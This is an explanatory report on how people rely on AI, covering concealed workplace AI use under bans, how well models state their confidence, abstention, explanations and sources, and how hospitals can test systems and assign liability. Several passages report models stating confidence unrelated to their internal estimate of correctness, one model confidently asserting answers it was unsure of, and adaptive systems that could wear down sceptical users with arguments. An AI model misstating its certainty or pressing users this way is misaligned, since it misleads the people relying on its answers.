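Much of the variation comes from what each survey counted. An employee can break a policy while using an approved tool, for example by giving it confidential data. Employees can also bring their own tools to work with their manager's approval, so the 78% figure doesn't measure secrecy. People who are reluctant to admit using AI may not be hiding it. The 61% figure comes closest to measuring covert use, but it would include someone who didn't disclose using AI for a single email.

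The surveys also cover different groups. Deloitte's figure is a share of all workers, only 63% of whom had used AI at work. Among those who had, about 15% used disapproved tools. Microsoft and LinkedIn counted only people who used AI. In the same report of Deloitte's survey, a chart heading puts the share of UK workers who use "unsanctioned" tools at nearly a quarter, perhaps because the term includes tools that an employer has never ruled on.

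None of these differences obviously explains why Deloitte found almost 10% using disapproved tools while the other survey found 66% using banned ones. The sponsors' interests may be part of the reason. Microsoft sells AI to employers, who may be more willing to buy it if they think their staff will use AI anyway. Deloitte and KPMG also have an interest, since they advise companies on AI. The surveys support the claim that covert use is common, but they don't establish how common.

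Records of actual behavior avoid some of these problems. Cyberhaven, which tracks how data moves inside companies, found that a third of employees accessed AI through personal accounts. But Cyberhaven sells data security, and employees who use personal accounts aren't necessarily hiding their AI use.

### What people lose by admitting it

Workers have some reason to hide their AI use. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,400 people. Participants who imagined using AI at work expected others to see them as lazier and less competent than if they had used a different kind of tool, and were less willing to tell their managers about the tool. Their fears were realistic, since other participants did rate workers who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who got other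 help. But people who often used AI themselves did not hold its use against job candidates.

Honesty also seems to reduce trust. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning from that person that they had used AI. Trust fell further if somebody else exposed the use. A person who thinks only of their reputation will therefore do better to keep quiet when:

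chance of exposure × cost of exposure < cost of admitting it

If people who hide their AI use have a one in six chance of being caught, as may have been the case at ICML, they are better off hiding it unless being caught is more than six times as bad for them as admitting it. Under a ban, people who admit it can also be formally punished, which gives them more reason to hide it.

When people can't hide their use, disapproval may reduce it instead. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, David Almog hired 450 remote workers to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. When workers knew that their evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, fear of looking bad led them to follow its recommendations less often, and they performed worse.

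Some people have more to lose than their colleagues by giving up AI. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (Cha, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 39 blind and low-vision people who work in software. A sighted programmer can spot a missing bracket by glancing at the screen, but someone using a screen reader, which reads the text aloud, may have to go through a thousand lines. One participant said this could take a whole day, while ChatGPT named the line immediately. Eight participants worked, or had worked, for employers that banned AI, and five of them admitted using it in secret. Three interviewees described using it on their own laptops. One said the alternative was to be slower and less productive, and another said there was no choice because some tools were inaccessible.

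Eight people are too few to estimate how common this is. But the interviews show that a ban can burden some people far more than others in the same job, and that disapproval can lead managers to keep secrets too. One participant, who sometimes supervised colleagues, had ignored their unauthorised AI use because they seemed to use it responsibly and their work had improved. Another, whose employer allowed some AI, described their use only in general terms for fear that details would lead to new restrictions.

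### How hidden use does harm

People who hide their AI use often choose tools that their employer hasn't checked. James Longster, a technology lawyer quoted in Claims Journal, says an unauthorised tool is nearly always a consumer version, which will use what people type to train future models. Canale and Soulis report that Samsung banned generative AI for its staff in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Cyberhaven found that almost 40% of interactions with AI involved sensitive data.

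Samsung's leak came before its ban, so the ban didn't cause it. IBM's 2025 study of data breaches found that one organisation in five had suffered a breach because of unapproved AI. Organisations where staff used a lot of unapproved AI paid an average of $670,000 more per breach. But companies that don't know what software their staff use may also have weak security in other ways, so unapproved AI may not account for the whole difference.

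Secrecy also makes it harder to get help checking AI output. Blind programmers told Cha and colleagues that they often couldn't verify it without asking a sighted colleague. Under a ban, they would have to admit breaking the rules to get that help, or else trust an answer they can't check. Others face a milder form of this problem. A junior analyst who secretly used a chatbot can ask a senior colleague to review a report, but can't warn them to watch for the kinds of errors chatbots make.

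People who hide their AI use may often check the output anyway. Among ICML reviewers who had used language models, 83.7% said they had read and verified the output very or extremely carefully. This figure combines permitted and prohibited use, and people may exaggerate how careful they are. People breaking a rule also have an extra reason to check, because an obvious AI mistake could expose them. However, they have most reason to look for signs of AI, such as odd phrasing, which may have little to do with whether the content is right.

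An organisation can't learn from errors that nobody reports. Penda Health could audit 100 of its assistant's outputs, and later change how the assistant worked, because it knew where clinicians were using it. Suppose 20 people in an office use the same chatbot, which keeps making the same mistake, and each has a 10% chance of noticing it and telling the others. The chance that at least one person reports the mistake is 88% if they all use the chatbot openly, but 34% if 16 of them hide their use and say nothing.

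The risks grow when people secretly use AI agents, which act with all the permissions of the person using them. Canale and Soulis point out that agents also leave behind scripts and automations, which the organisation doesn't know about either. Their software for finding agents on company computers detected an intermittently running agent in about one scan in three.

### Would people hide it without a ban?

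People have reasons to hide AI use besides bans and distrust, so covert use alone doesn't show that either caused it. In Deloitte's survey, 63% of workers worried that their manager might think AI could do their job. Someone with that fear might hide their use even from an employer who favors AI. Others want credit for the work, whether or not AI is banned. Kim and colleagues note that more than half of employees in the Melbourne and KPMG study reported hiding their use and presenting AI output as their own.

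Some unauthorised use also results from a lack of rules rather than from strict ones. Half of the AI users in Deloitte's survey said they had received no formal guidance or training. An employee who has never seen a policy may unknowingly use a tool the employer would reject. Clear guidance and approved tools might reduce such use, but they wouldn't remove workers' fear of being replaced.

To isolate a ban's effect on secrecy, researchers would have to assign similar workplaces to ban or allow AI, then measure how much people used it and how much of that use they hid. The ICML experiment comes closest, but it measured signs of AI in reviews rather than concealment. It does show that a ban can reduce AI use without coming close to ending it, and the crowd-work experiment suggests the same. The studies of ChatGPT's geographical restrictions and Italy's ban are less informative about workplaces,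 because a worker who evades a national block may have nothing to hide from a manager.

Whether such a partial reduction makes people safer depends on how much more harm covert use does than open use. Suppose first that everyone would use AI openly if it were allowed, and that anyone who uses it under a ban does so covertly. Leaving aside the benefits of AI, the ban reduces total harm only if:

harm per covert use / harm per open use < use without the ban / use under the ban

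At ICML, signs of AI fell by a fifth, from 64.6 to 51.8, a ratio of about 1.25. A ban that worked as well elsewhere would do more harm than good if covert use were more than 1.25 times as harmful as open use. In the crowd-work experiment, use fell by half, which raises the threshold to 2.

The case against bans weakens if people would hide much of their AI use anyway. If they would hide 60% of it without a ban, the limit for an ICML-style ban rises from 1.25 to 2. A ban that halved use would then always reduce harm, because covert use would fall too. A ban is therefore riskier for an employer whose staff already talk openly about using AI than for one whose staff hide it.

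## What must an AI system show its users so that they rely on it well?

People who use AI must decide whether to follow each answer. The answer alone gives them little to go on, because chatbots write right and wrong answers in the same fluent style. Designers can add a confidence figure, an admission of ignorance, an explanation, links to sources or a pause. Some of these additions raise people's sensitivity, which is their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Others only move their response criterion, which is how willing they are to accept answers in general. General warnings often have this second effect.

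### Stated confidence

A system's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. If only 60 out of 100 such answers are right, the system is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A user who would get 70 of those questions right alone has good reason to follow a system that seems to get 80 right, but gets 10 fewer right by doing so.

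To help users decide which answers to rely on, a system's stated confidence must vary between answers as well as be calibrated. A system that is right on 70 questions out of 100 could state 70% every time and be perfectly calibrated, but this would never help anyone choose between its answers. Suppose another system also gets 70 right, but correctly states 95% on half the questions and 45% on the rest. If the user is right 70% of the time on both halves, she can follow the system on the first half and rely on herself for the second. She then gets 82.5 right on average, compared with 70 for either her or the system alone.

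Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how much confidence labels matter in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, and answered again. A label described the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident. Half the suggestions were right, whereas people in a pilot study had solved only about a quarter of the puzzles alone. The label was helpful on eight puzzles, showing high confidence in a right suggestion or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven and showed moderate confidence on the other five.

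Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with helpful labels but by only 2 points on those with misleading labels. Misleading labels led people to follow more of the wrong suggestions and reject more of the right ones. People seem to have trusted the labels, even though nearly half of the high and low labels were misleading.

The 2-point figure doesn't measure the harm of ordinary overconfidence. A system that states 80% when it should state 60% may still be right more often when it states 80% than when it states 50%. The misleading labels, by contrast, were backwards. Everyone also saw the same labels on the same puzzles, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

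Participants rated highly confident advice as more useful than unconfident advice (2.48 versus 1.87 on a four-point scale). They rated advice with helpful labels only slightly above advice with misleading ones (2.21 versus 2.09). A developer who relied on user ratings to compare designs might therefore choose a system that sounds confident, whether or not it is right.

Fregosi and colleagues cite an opposing result by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), who found that making an AI look more confident than it was could improve people's decisions. This could happen where people give good advice too little weight, because the exaggerated confidence leads them to give it more. But it would also make them rely more on wrong answers, and it would probably stop working once they noticed the exaggeration.

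### How well do models know when they are wrong?

Whether stated confidence helps users depends on how accurate it is. For a benchmark published in July 2026, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Some questions needed careful arithmetic. Others asked for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, or the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models gave an answer and a probability that it was right, which the researchers graded with the Brier score:

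Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, although it was one of the newest Google models in the test. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same generation.

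The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so a bad score doesn't always mean bad calibration. A model that stated 60% confidence every time and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.24, worse than the honest guesser. But no calibrated model can be expected to score above 0.25, as Flash-Lite did, so its stated confidence was clearly misleading.

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 very hard questions. When it first came out, models were right less than 10% of the time, and their calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy) was above 80 points. The leaderboard now includes newer models, and nine of the ten most accurate have a published calibration error, ranging from 20 to 57 points.

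Some of this improvement comes from models answering more questions correctly. A model that always stated 94% confidence would have an error of 84 if it were right 10% of the time, and about 39 if it were right 55% of the time. The most accurate model on the list is right 54.8% of the time and has an error of 39. The second most accurate is right 46.5% of the time, but its error is only 20. Overconfidence is probably less severe on everyday questions, because the exam's creators picked questions that earlier models had failed.

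Models may also have better internal estimates of whether they are right than the ones they give users. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that their stated confidence follows a separate and nearly unrelated signal. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal signal greatly improved calibration. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models asked for a percentage state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Larger models have a version of this problem too. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which its model Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

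### Declining to answer

A system can also withhold answers that are likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention. In the earlier example, the clinician gets 700 of 1,000 cases right alone, and the AI gets 850 right. Suppose the AI gets only half of 200 particular cases right, while the clinician still gets 70% of them right. If the AI declines to answer those 200, she gets 140 of them right by herself and 750 of the others right by following it, for a total of 890. If it declined 200 cases at random instead, her total would be 820, 30 fewer than if it had always answered.

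Models differ greatly in how often they admit ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on factual questions and defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its scores imply a hallucination rate of about 70%.

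Leaving aside partly correct answers, the published scores imply that another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, answers about 59 of 100 questions correctly and 5 wrongly, and declines the rest, while Fable answers 68 correctly and 22 wrongly. So when Carbon gives an answer, it is right about 93% of the time, compared with about 76% for Fable. Someone with no other source of information may still prefer Fable, but someone who can look up whatever Carbon declines would probably do better with Carbon. The benchmark leaves out questions that have become too easy, so both models should make fewer errors in everyday use.

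These calculations assume that people treat the remaining advice as they did before. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested whether they do. In the experiment, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. They picked an option, saw a message from an AI, and could then change their minds. For one group, the AI always gave advice. The other group read that it would advise only when it judged its input to be beneficial, and on two of the middle four decisions they saw the words "No advice available". Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option:

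| | AI always advised | AI was sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| **People who thought themselves expert** | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| **Everyone else** | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall in the second row may be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions is statistically significant. The self-described experts were the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest. People's ratings of their own skills predicted how they reacted to the silences, but their actual accuracy on the tasks did not.

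The silences changed how willing people were to accept advice in general. Better advice can't explain these results, because the silences were random and the AI was always right. Its accuracy is also why the change helped the self-described experts. If the AI had often been wrong, the same willingness would have led them into more mistakes.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own opinion. Self-described experts reported less effort when the AI sometimes gave no advice. Those who always received advice also seemed to become less willing to accept it as the session went on. But the researchers estimate that the reduction in effort raised acceptance by only about 2 percentage points, far less than the 15-point gap in the table.

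In place of the silences, the comparison group also saw an unusual recommendation to choose a different but equally good option. This may have irritated people who were sure of their choice, although how often the AI disagreed with them didn't predict whether they accepted its advice later.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

When a system does answer, it can also give its reasons or link to its sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered eight hard yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional chatbot. The chatbot was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the chatbot, and the values of *d*′ and *c* that these shares imply:

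| | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 67% | 78% | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| **Explanation** | 78% | 83% | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| **Sources** | 73% | 68% | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| **Explanation and sources** | 80% | 77% | 0.1 | −0.8 |

Two of the *d*′ values are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers seemed more plausible than the true ones.

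Explanations mostly made people more willing to agree, whether or not the chatbot was right. Without sources, participants rated its justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically (5.52 and 5.51 out of 7), so they couldn't use an explanation's apparent quality to tell whether an answer was right. Links to sources barely changed people's overall willingness to agree, but people who had them agreed with more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

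The links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Some participants wrote that they had become suspicious of answers without sources. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link did better, answering correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. This comparison isn't randomised, and even those who opened a link were usually wrong. The sources were also real and mostly accurate. In the study of doctors and skin disease, sources that seemed to support a wrong answer made doctors much more likely to accept it.

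At the rates in this experiment, adding an explanation to the sources would improve people's answers overall only if the chatbot were right more than 57% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, people would answer about 74% of questions correctly with both and 69% with sources alone. They would get 90% right by adopting every answer, so none of these displays came close to making people rely on an accurate chatbot as much as they should.

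Contradictions also helped people spot wrong answers. In three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, the chatbot contradicted itself. For example, it claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People still agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory wrong answers, compared with 83% of the consistent ones. The 70% figure comes from only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

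Designers can look for contradictions by asking a model the same question several times. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had a small language model answer each question ten times and used the share of answers that matched the most common answer as its confidence. They found this measure better calibrated than the confidence the model stated when asked.

### The wording of doubt

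Many chatbots express uncertainty in words instead of percentages. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested such wording in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use the internet. Three groups also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal phrase like "It's not clear, but it seems like".

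| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| **No AI** | 74.2% |
| **AI, no doubt expressed** | 63.9% |
| **AI, first-person doubt** | 72.8% |
| **AI, impersonal doubt** | 67.9% |

People were significantly more accurate when the AI expressed doubt in the first person than when it gave plain answers. Impersonal doubt produced a smaller gain, which may be due to chance. But the researchers had added the expressions of doubt at random, so the doubt did not indicate which answers were wrong.

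In the first-person group, people agreed with 92% of right answers and 56% of wrong ones when the AI expressed no doubt. When it expressed doubt, they agreed with 89% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones. By the earlier formulas, *d*′ was about 1.3 in both cases, while *c* rose from −0.8 to −0.6. An expression of doubt made people slightly less willing to agree with that answer but no better at telling whether it was right.

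The group as a whole nevertheless rejected more of the wrong answers than the group that saw plain answers, without rejecting more of the right ones. One likely reason is that doubt prompted people to look elsewhere. They reported searching the internet for 34% of the doubtful answers and 23% of the others. But the groups didn't differ significantly in how much they searched overall, so this explanation isn't certain.

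The group without AI did best, but this is limited support for refusing to use AI, because the AI was wrong half the time. Almost everyone in that group searched the internet, while people who saw plain AI answers seldom did. On questions the AI got right, people with plain answers were correct 88.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% for people without AI. On questions it got wrong, the figures were 33.0% and 64.7%. At those rates, access to the AI would improve people's accuracy if it were right more than about 75% of the time.

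Companies may have a commercial reason to leave expressions of doubt out of their systems' answers. Kim and colleagues found that people were less willing to use a system that expressed doubt in the first person (2.91 on a five-point scale) than one that expressed no doubt (3.25).

### Making people pause

Designers can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that such "cognitive forcing" can reduce over-reliance. Srinivasan and Thomason tried a simple version by making people who had just reported high trust in the AI wait ten seconds after seeing its advice before they could give a final answer. The wait reduced over-reliance and improved decisions. People with low trust instead saw a ten-second message that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning, and this had little effect.

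A pause gives people no new information about the answer, so it can help only those who know enough to find a mistake but would otherwise have answered too quickly. Participants in this experiment had degrees and were answering school science questions, which similar people got right 67% of the time without help. A pause would probably do less for someone with no way to judge the answer. The experiment was also small, with only about 30 people in each condition.

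### Adapting to the user's trust

The pause was part of a set of experiments on systems that respond to how much the user currently trusts them. Participants answered 30 questions. After each one, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In some experiments, the participants were doctors diagnosing invented patients. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

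Srinivasan and Thomason therefore showed people an argument for the AI's answer when their trust was below 5, and reasons it might be wrong when their trust was above 8. They tested this first with a simulated AI and then with a real language model, Llama 3.1, on the science questions. The results with Llama, for cases where people initially disagreed with it, were:

| | Same display for everyone | Display adapted to trust |
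|---|---|---|
| **Right advice rejected when trust was low** | 65% | 44% |
| **Wrong advice accepted when trust was high** | 56% | 42% |
| **Right decisions when trust was low or high** | 58% | 68% |

Supporting arguments tend to increase reliance, and counter-arguments tend to reduce it. The benefit comes largely from choosing which kind to show each person, whereas a general warning pushes everyone in the same direction. In the experiments with a simulated AI, always showing the same kind of argument worked less well, and constant supporting arguments made the doctors' decisions worse. People in those experiments also had to wait 15 seconds after a supporting argument appeared, so the wait may explain part of the argument's effect.

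A fixed threshold doesn't depend on whether the trust is deserved. A user who gives an excellent system a 9 may be right, and constant counter-arguments could lead them to reject good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing people's trust with the system's reliability.

It is also hard to know how much a person trusts a system without asking. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from earlier interactions, and the best correlated at only 0.51 with the trust people reported. Participants also learned the right answer every time, which users of real systems seldom do. Jones and colleagues found that without feedback, people may follow a bad assistant as readily as a good one, so their trust would be a poor guide to what they need to see.

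A system that responds to doubt with more arguments could also be dangerous. If its answer is wrong, or its developer profits from agreement, those arguments can wear down a sceptical user. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system is tracking their trust, but a user who knows this may still be unable to tell help from manipulation.

### Information the user lacks

Like a persuasive argument, a display is evidence about an answer only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones, or the reverse. In the experiment with sources, contradictions appeared in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers and in none for right answers, so seeing one was strong evidence of a mistake. Randomly added expressions of doubt appear equally often with right and wrong answers, and the maximum confidence that small models tend to state is almost equally common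 with both. Such displays can change how much people rely on a system, but they don't help people judge when to rely on it.

Accurate information about a system's weaknesses is useless if the user has nothing better to fall back on. In the abstention example, the AI was right on 50% of 200 hard cases and the clinician on 70%. If those cases were hard for her too, and she was right on only 45% of them, she would get 90 right when the AI abstained, but 100 if it showed its low-confidence answers and she followed them. Confidence figures are most useful when the system and its user tend to make different mistakes.

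The users in the medical experiment seem to have benefited from expressions of doubt that carried no information, but they could look up the missing information online. A clinician with no colleague to ask and no time to search depends on the system's own signals being accurate.

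## What must institutions do so that people rely on AI well?

The institutions that buy, run and regulate AI systems need to check whether the systems' confidence figures are accurate, pass on reports of failures, and decide what happens to staff who admit using AI. A clinician can't easily check the figures herself, because she sees too few cases and often never learns how they turned out. She also won't hear about failures at other hospitals unless somebody tells her, and she can't decide how her colleagues are treated.

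In a hypothetical hospital, an AI reads 1,000 scans a week, and radiologists have time to recheck 150. The hospital has to decide which 150 to recheck and what its staff should do about the other 850.

### Testing each system on each kind of task

The hospital starts by comparing the AI's readings with confirmed diagnoses for each kind of scan:

| Kind of scan | Scans a week | AI's error rate | Errors a week |
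|---|---|---|---|
| **Head** | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| **Chest** | 600 | 2% | 12 |
| **Wrist or ankle** | 300 | 8% | 24 |

The AI is wrong on 4.1% of scans overall, but that figure is a poor guide for a doctor reading a particular scan. It would also mislead a sports clinic that used the AI only for wrists and ankles, where the error rate is about twice as high. A developer's own figures can mislead in the same way, because they may come from different patients and scanners. Many US hospitals relied on such figures, or none, when they adopted the sepsis alarm.

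These tests need many cases. If the AI gets 5 of 100 head scans wrong, its true error rate could be from about 2% to 11% (a 95% interval). If it gets 20 of 400 wrong, the range narrows to between 3% and 8%. A radiologist in a team of 20 who sees about five head scans a week would need 80 weeks to see 400, while the hospital's whole team would see that many in four weeks.

Testers should read each scan before seeing the AI's answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. A tester misled this way would miss some of the AI's errors and rate it too highly.

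### Retesting after updates

Test results go out of date when the system changes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks that models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). A company that still relies on its test of a chatbot from a year ago may be rejecting a lot of good advice from the chatbot's successor. But METR's figures come largely from software tasks, so a hospital can't use them to judge how quickly AI systems that read medical scans are improving.

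An update can also make a system worse at some tasks while improving it overall. Suppose a new version of the hospital's AI cuts the error rate on wrists and ankles from 8% to 2% but raises it on head scans from 5% to 12%. Total errors fall from 41 a week to 30, so the developer can truthfully announce a more accurate product, even though errors on head scans, the most dangerous kind, have more than doubled.

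To catch this, the hospital can keep 400 head scans with confirmed diagnoses and run every new version on them before doctors start using it. The old version would get about 20 wrong and the new one about 48, a gap too large to be chance. The hospital must not give these scans to the developer, because an AI trained on them would do better on the test than on new patients. It also needs a contract requiring the developer to announce updates, because it can't test for a change it doesn't know about.

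### Deciding what to check

With error rates for each kind of scan, the hospital can work out where its 150 rechecks will do most good:

harm prevented by a check = AI's error rate × harm done by an error × share of errors the check catches

Suppose doctors judge that a mistake on a chest scan does 5 times as much harm as one on a wrist or ankle, and that a mistake on a head scan does 20 times as much. If a recheck catches every error, it prevents 1 unit of harm on a head scan (5% × 20), 0.1 on a chest scan and 0.08 on a wrist or ankle. Without any rechecks, the AI's errors would do 184 units of harm a week. The results of three ways of using the rechecks are:

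| Scans that staff recheck | Errors caught | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| **150 at random** | 6 | 28 |
| **150 wrists and ankles, where errors are most common** | 12 | 12 |
| **All 100 head scans and 50 chest scans** | 6 | 105 |

Concentrating rechecks on the scans with the highest error rate catches the most errors but prevents the least harm. The best plan catches no more errors than random checking but prevents almost four times as much harm. If the AI also gave accurate confidence figures, staff could use them to choose which 50 chest scans to recheck.

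If a proper recheck takes ten minutes, the radiologists have 25 hours a week for rechecking, so dividing their time equally among all 1,000 scans would allow 90 seconds for each. That would prevent more harm than the best plan only if a 90-second check caught more than 57% of errors (105 / 184). A hospital that could afford more radiologists might reasonably recheck every scan, but requiring it to do so with its current staff would probably make patients less safe.

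The hospital shouldn't use all its rechecks on the scans it already knows are risky. If nobody rechecks wrist scans, nobody will notice when the AI gets worse at reading them. Suppose staff use 30 of the 150 rechecks on scans picked at random from the chest, wrist and ankle scans, and assign the other 120 as before. This prevents 104.8 units of harm instead of 105, so the hospital gets an early warning with almost no increase in harm.

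### Approved tools and safe disclosure

Testing protects patients only if staff use the tools the hospital has tested. Surveys suggest that covert use of AI is common. A radiologist who wants help wording a report may paste a patient's details into a personal chatbot if the hospital offers nothing better.

*LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* (Khojah, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with managers at 11 companies about their rules for chatbots. Some companies that restricted chatbots in software development admitted they had limited control over what engineers used. Two of them, in aviation and car-making, therefore offered a licensed or locally hosted chatbot as a safer alternative, but didn't promote it much, largely because of the cost. An IT services company supplied its own chatbots, blocked others with a firewall and trained staff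 every six months with material tailored to their jobs.

Khojah and colleagues warn that firewalls are easier to enforce than trust but may lead people to find workarounds. The managers they interviewed generally found training more effective than pointing staff to a policy document, and two companies put the policy in the chatbot because developers were likely to overlook it elsewhere. These are managers' impressions, and managers may not know about covert use. But the interviews show that companies can restrict AI without forcing staff to choose between using a personal account and going without AI.

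People may hide their use of an approved AI tool because admitting it can still damage their reputation. An institution can try to catch more of those who hide it, as ICML did, or it can make admission less damaging. If admitting AI use does people no harm, they gain nothing by hiding it, even if they are unlikely to be caught.

The hospital could make disclosure routine by asking radiologists to attach the same short note to every report, listing which tool they used, what they used it for, and what they checked. Filling in the note isn't embarrassing when everyone does it. An approved tool can also record its own use, so people don't have to report it themselves. However, workers in Almog's experiment performed worse when an evaluator could see their reliance on AI. The hospital should therefore share these records with the people who study errors but not with those who decide on promotions.

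Such rules can't stop colleagues from privately thinking less of someone who uses AI. They also shouldn't protect all conduct. A hospital can promise not to punish a radiologist who reports an honest mistake with an approved tool, and still discipline one who keeps giving patients' data to an unapproved one.

### Collecting error reports

Rare failures are hard for a single hospital to find. Suppose the AI misreads one scan in 10,000 because of an unusual implant, which happens about five times a year at one hospital. If staff rechecked 15% of all scans, they would take 67 weeks on average to catch the first case. If 50 hospitals of the same size shared their reports, one of them would catch it in about nine days, and the others could start checking every patient with that implant.

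Error reports help people rely on AI well only if they cover people's mistakes as well as the AI's. If radiologists report every tumour the AI missed but never the ones it found but they dismissed, the records will make the AI look worse than it is and encourage staff to overrule it. Reports of AI errors alone would not have shown how much good advice clinicians at Penda Health set aside.

People also need a reason to report mistakes. The head of an education company told Khojah and colleagues that the firm treats mistakes as a chance for everyone to learn, because "there was also something wrong in our training or policies". That attitude is easier to keep up in a company with a handful of staff than in a large hospital with a legal department. A large organisation may need a written guarantee and a separate team to receive reports.

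### Giving reviewers time and authority

A reviewer who disagrees with the AI needs to be able to act on it. If overruling the AI means filling in a long form and explaining the delay to a manager, while agreeing takes one click, many will agree. The hospital could make both choices equally easy to record and send unresolved disagreements to a second radiologist who hasn't seen either answer.

A person may have formal authority to oversee an AI system but be unable to do so in practice. According to an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies that have to show who oversees their AI tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. The chart can't show whether the person named on it has ninety seconds or ten minutes to review each scan.

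The hospital can test its reviewers by adding scans with known AI errors to their queue and counting how many errors they catch. It can also check how often their overrides are right. When the AI gives a yes-or-no answer, overrides improve on it only if more than half of them are right. If reviewers are right in 80% of their overrides on head scans but 40% on chest scans, they should make the final decision on head scans but get a second opinion before overruling the AI on a chest scan. The hospital would learn little from counting overrides without checking whether they were right, and setting a target for overrides would encourage staff to disagree for the sake of it.

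### Settling who is liable

A radiologist's choice may depend less on what is best for the patient than on which mistake would get her into trouble. Suppose she and the AI disagree about whether a scan shows a fracture, and that either mistake would do the patient equal harm. She then serves the patient best by following the AI whenever it is more likely to be right than she is. If she wants to avoid blame, she will follow it only when:

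chance the AI is right > blame for wrongly following / (blame for wrongly following + blame for wrongly overriding)

If a hospital blames a clinician equally for following wrong AI advice and for overruling right advice, she can minimize her expected blame by following the AI whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. That is the correct threshold if both mistakes do equal harm. If the hospital blames her four times as much for following wrong advice, the threshold rises to 80%. The AI in the earlier example was right in 71% of disagreements, so with no other information she would overrule it every time they disagreed. If the hospital instead blames her four times as much for overruling right advice, the threshold falls to 20%, and she will approve almost anything. Blame should therefore be proportional to the harm each mistake does, regardless of whether she agreed with the AI.

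Making staff pay for errors can have other effects. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models doctors who can either confirm an AI's diagnosis in 5 minutes, with 90% accuracy, or make their own in 10 minutes, with 95% accuracy. The doctors bear part of the loss from each error, and the platform that employs them bears the rest. They choose to work independently only if:

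doctors' share of the loss > extra effort of working independently / (loss from an error × gain in accuracy)

In the paper's example, this is 60 / (2,000 × 0.05), or 60%. If errors did twice as much damage, 30% would be enough. But the platform's cheapest policy is to make doctors bear 40% of the loss, which leaves them confirming the AI's answers. Xiao finds that the gap between what suits the platform and what is best for society grows as errors become more serious. An employer that profits from speed may not set liability at the safest level.

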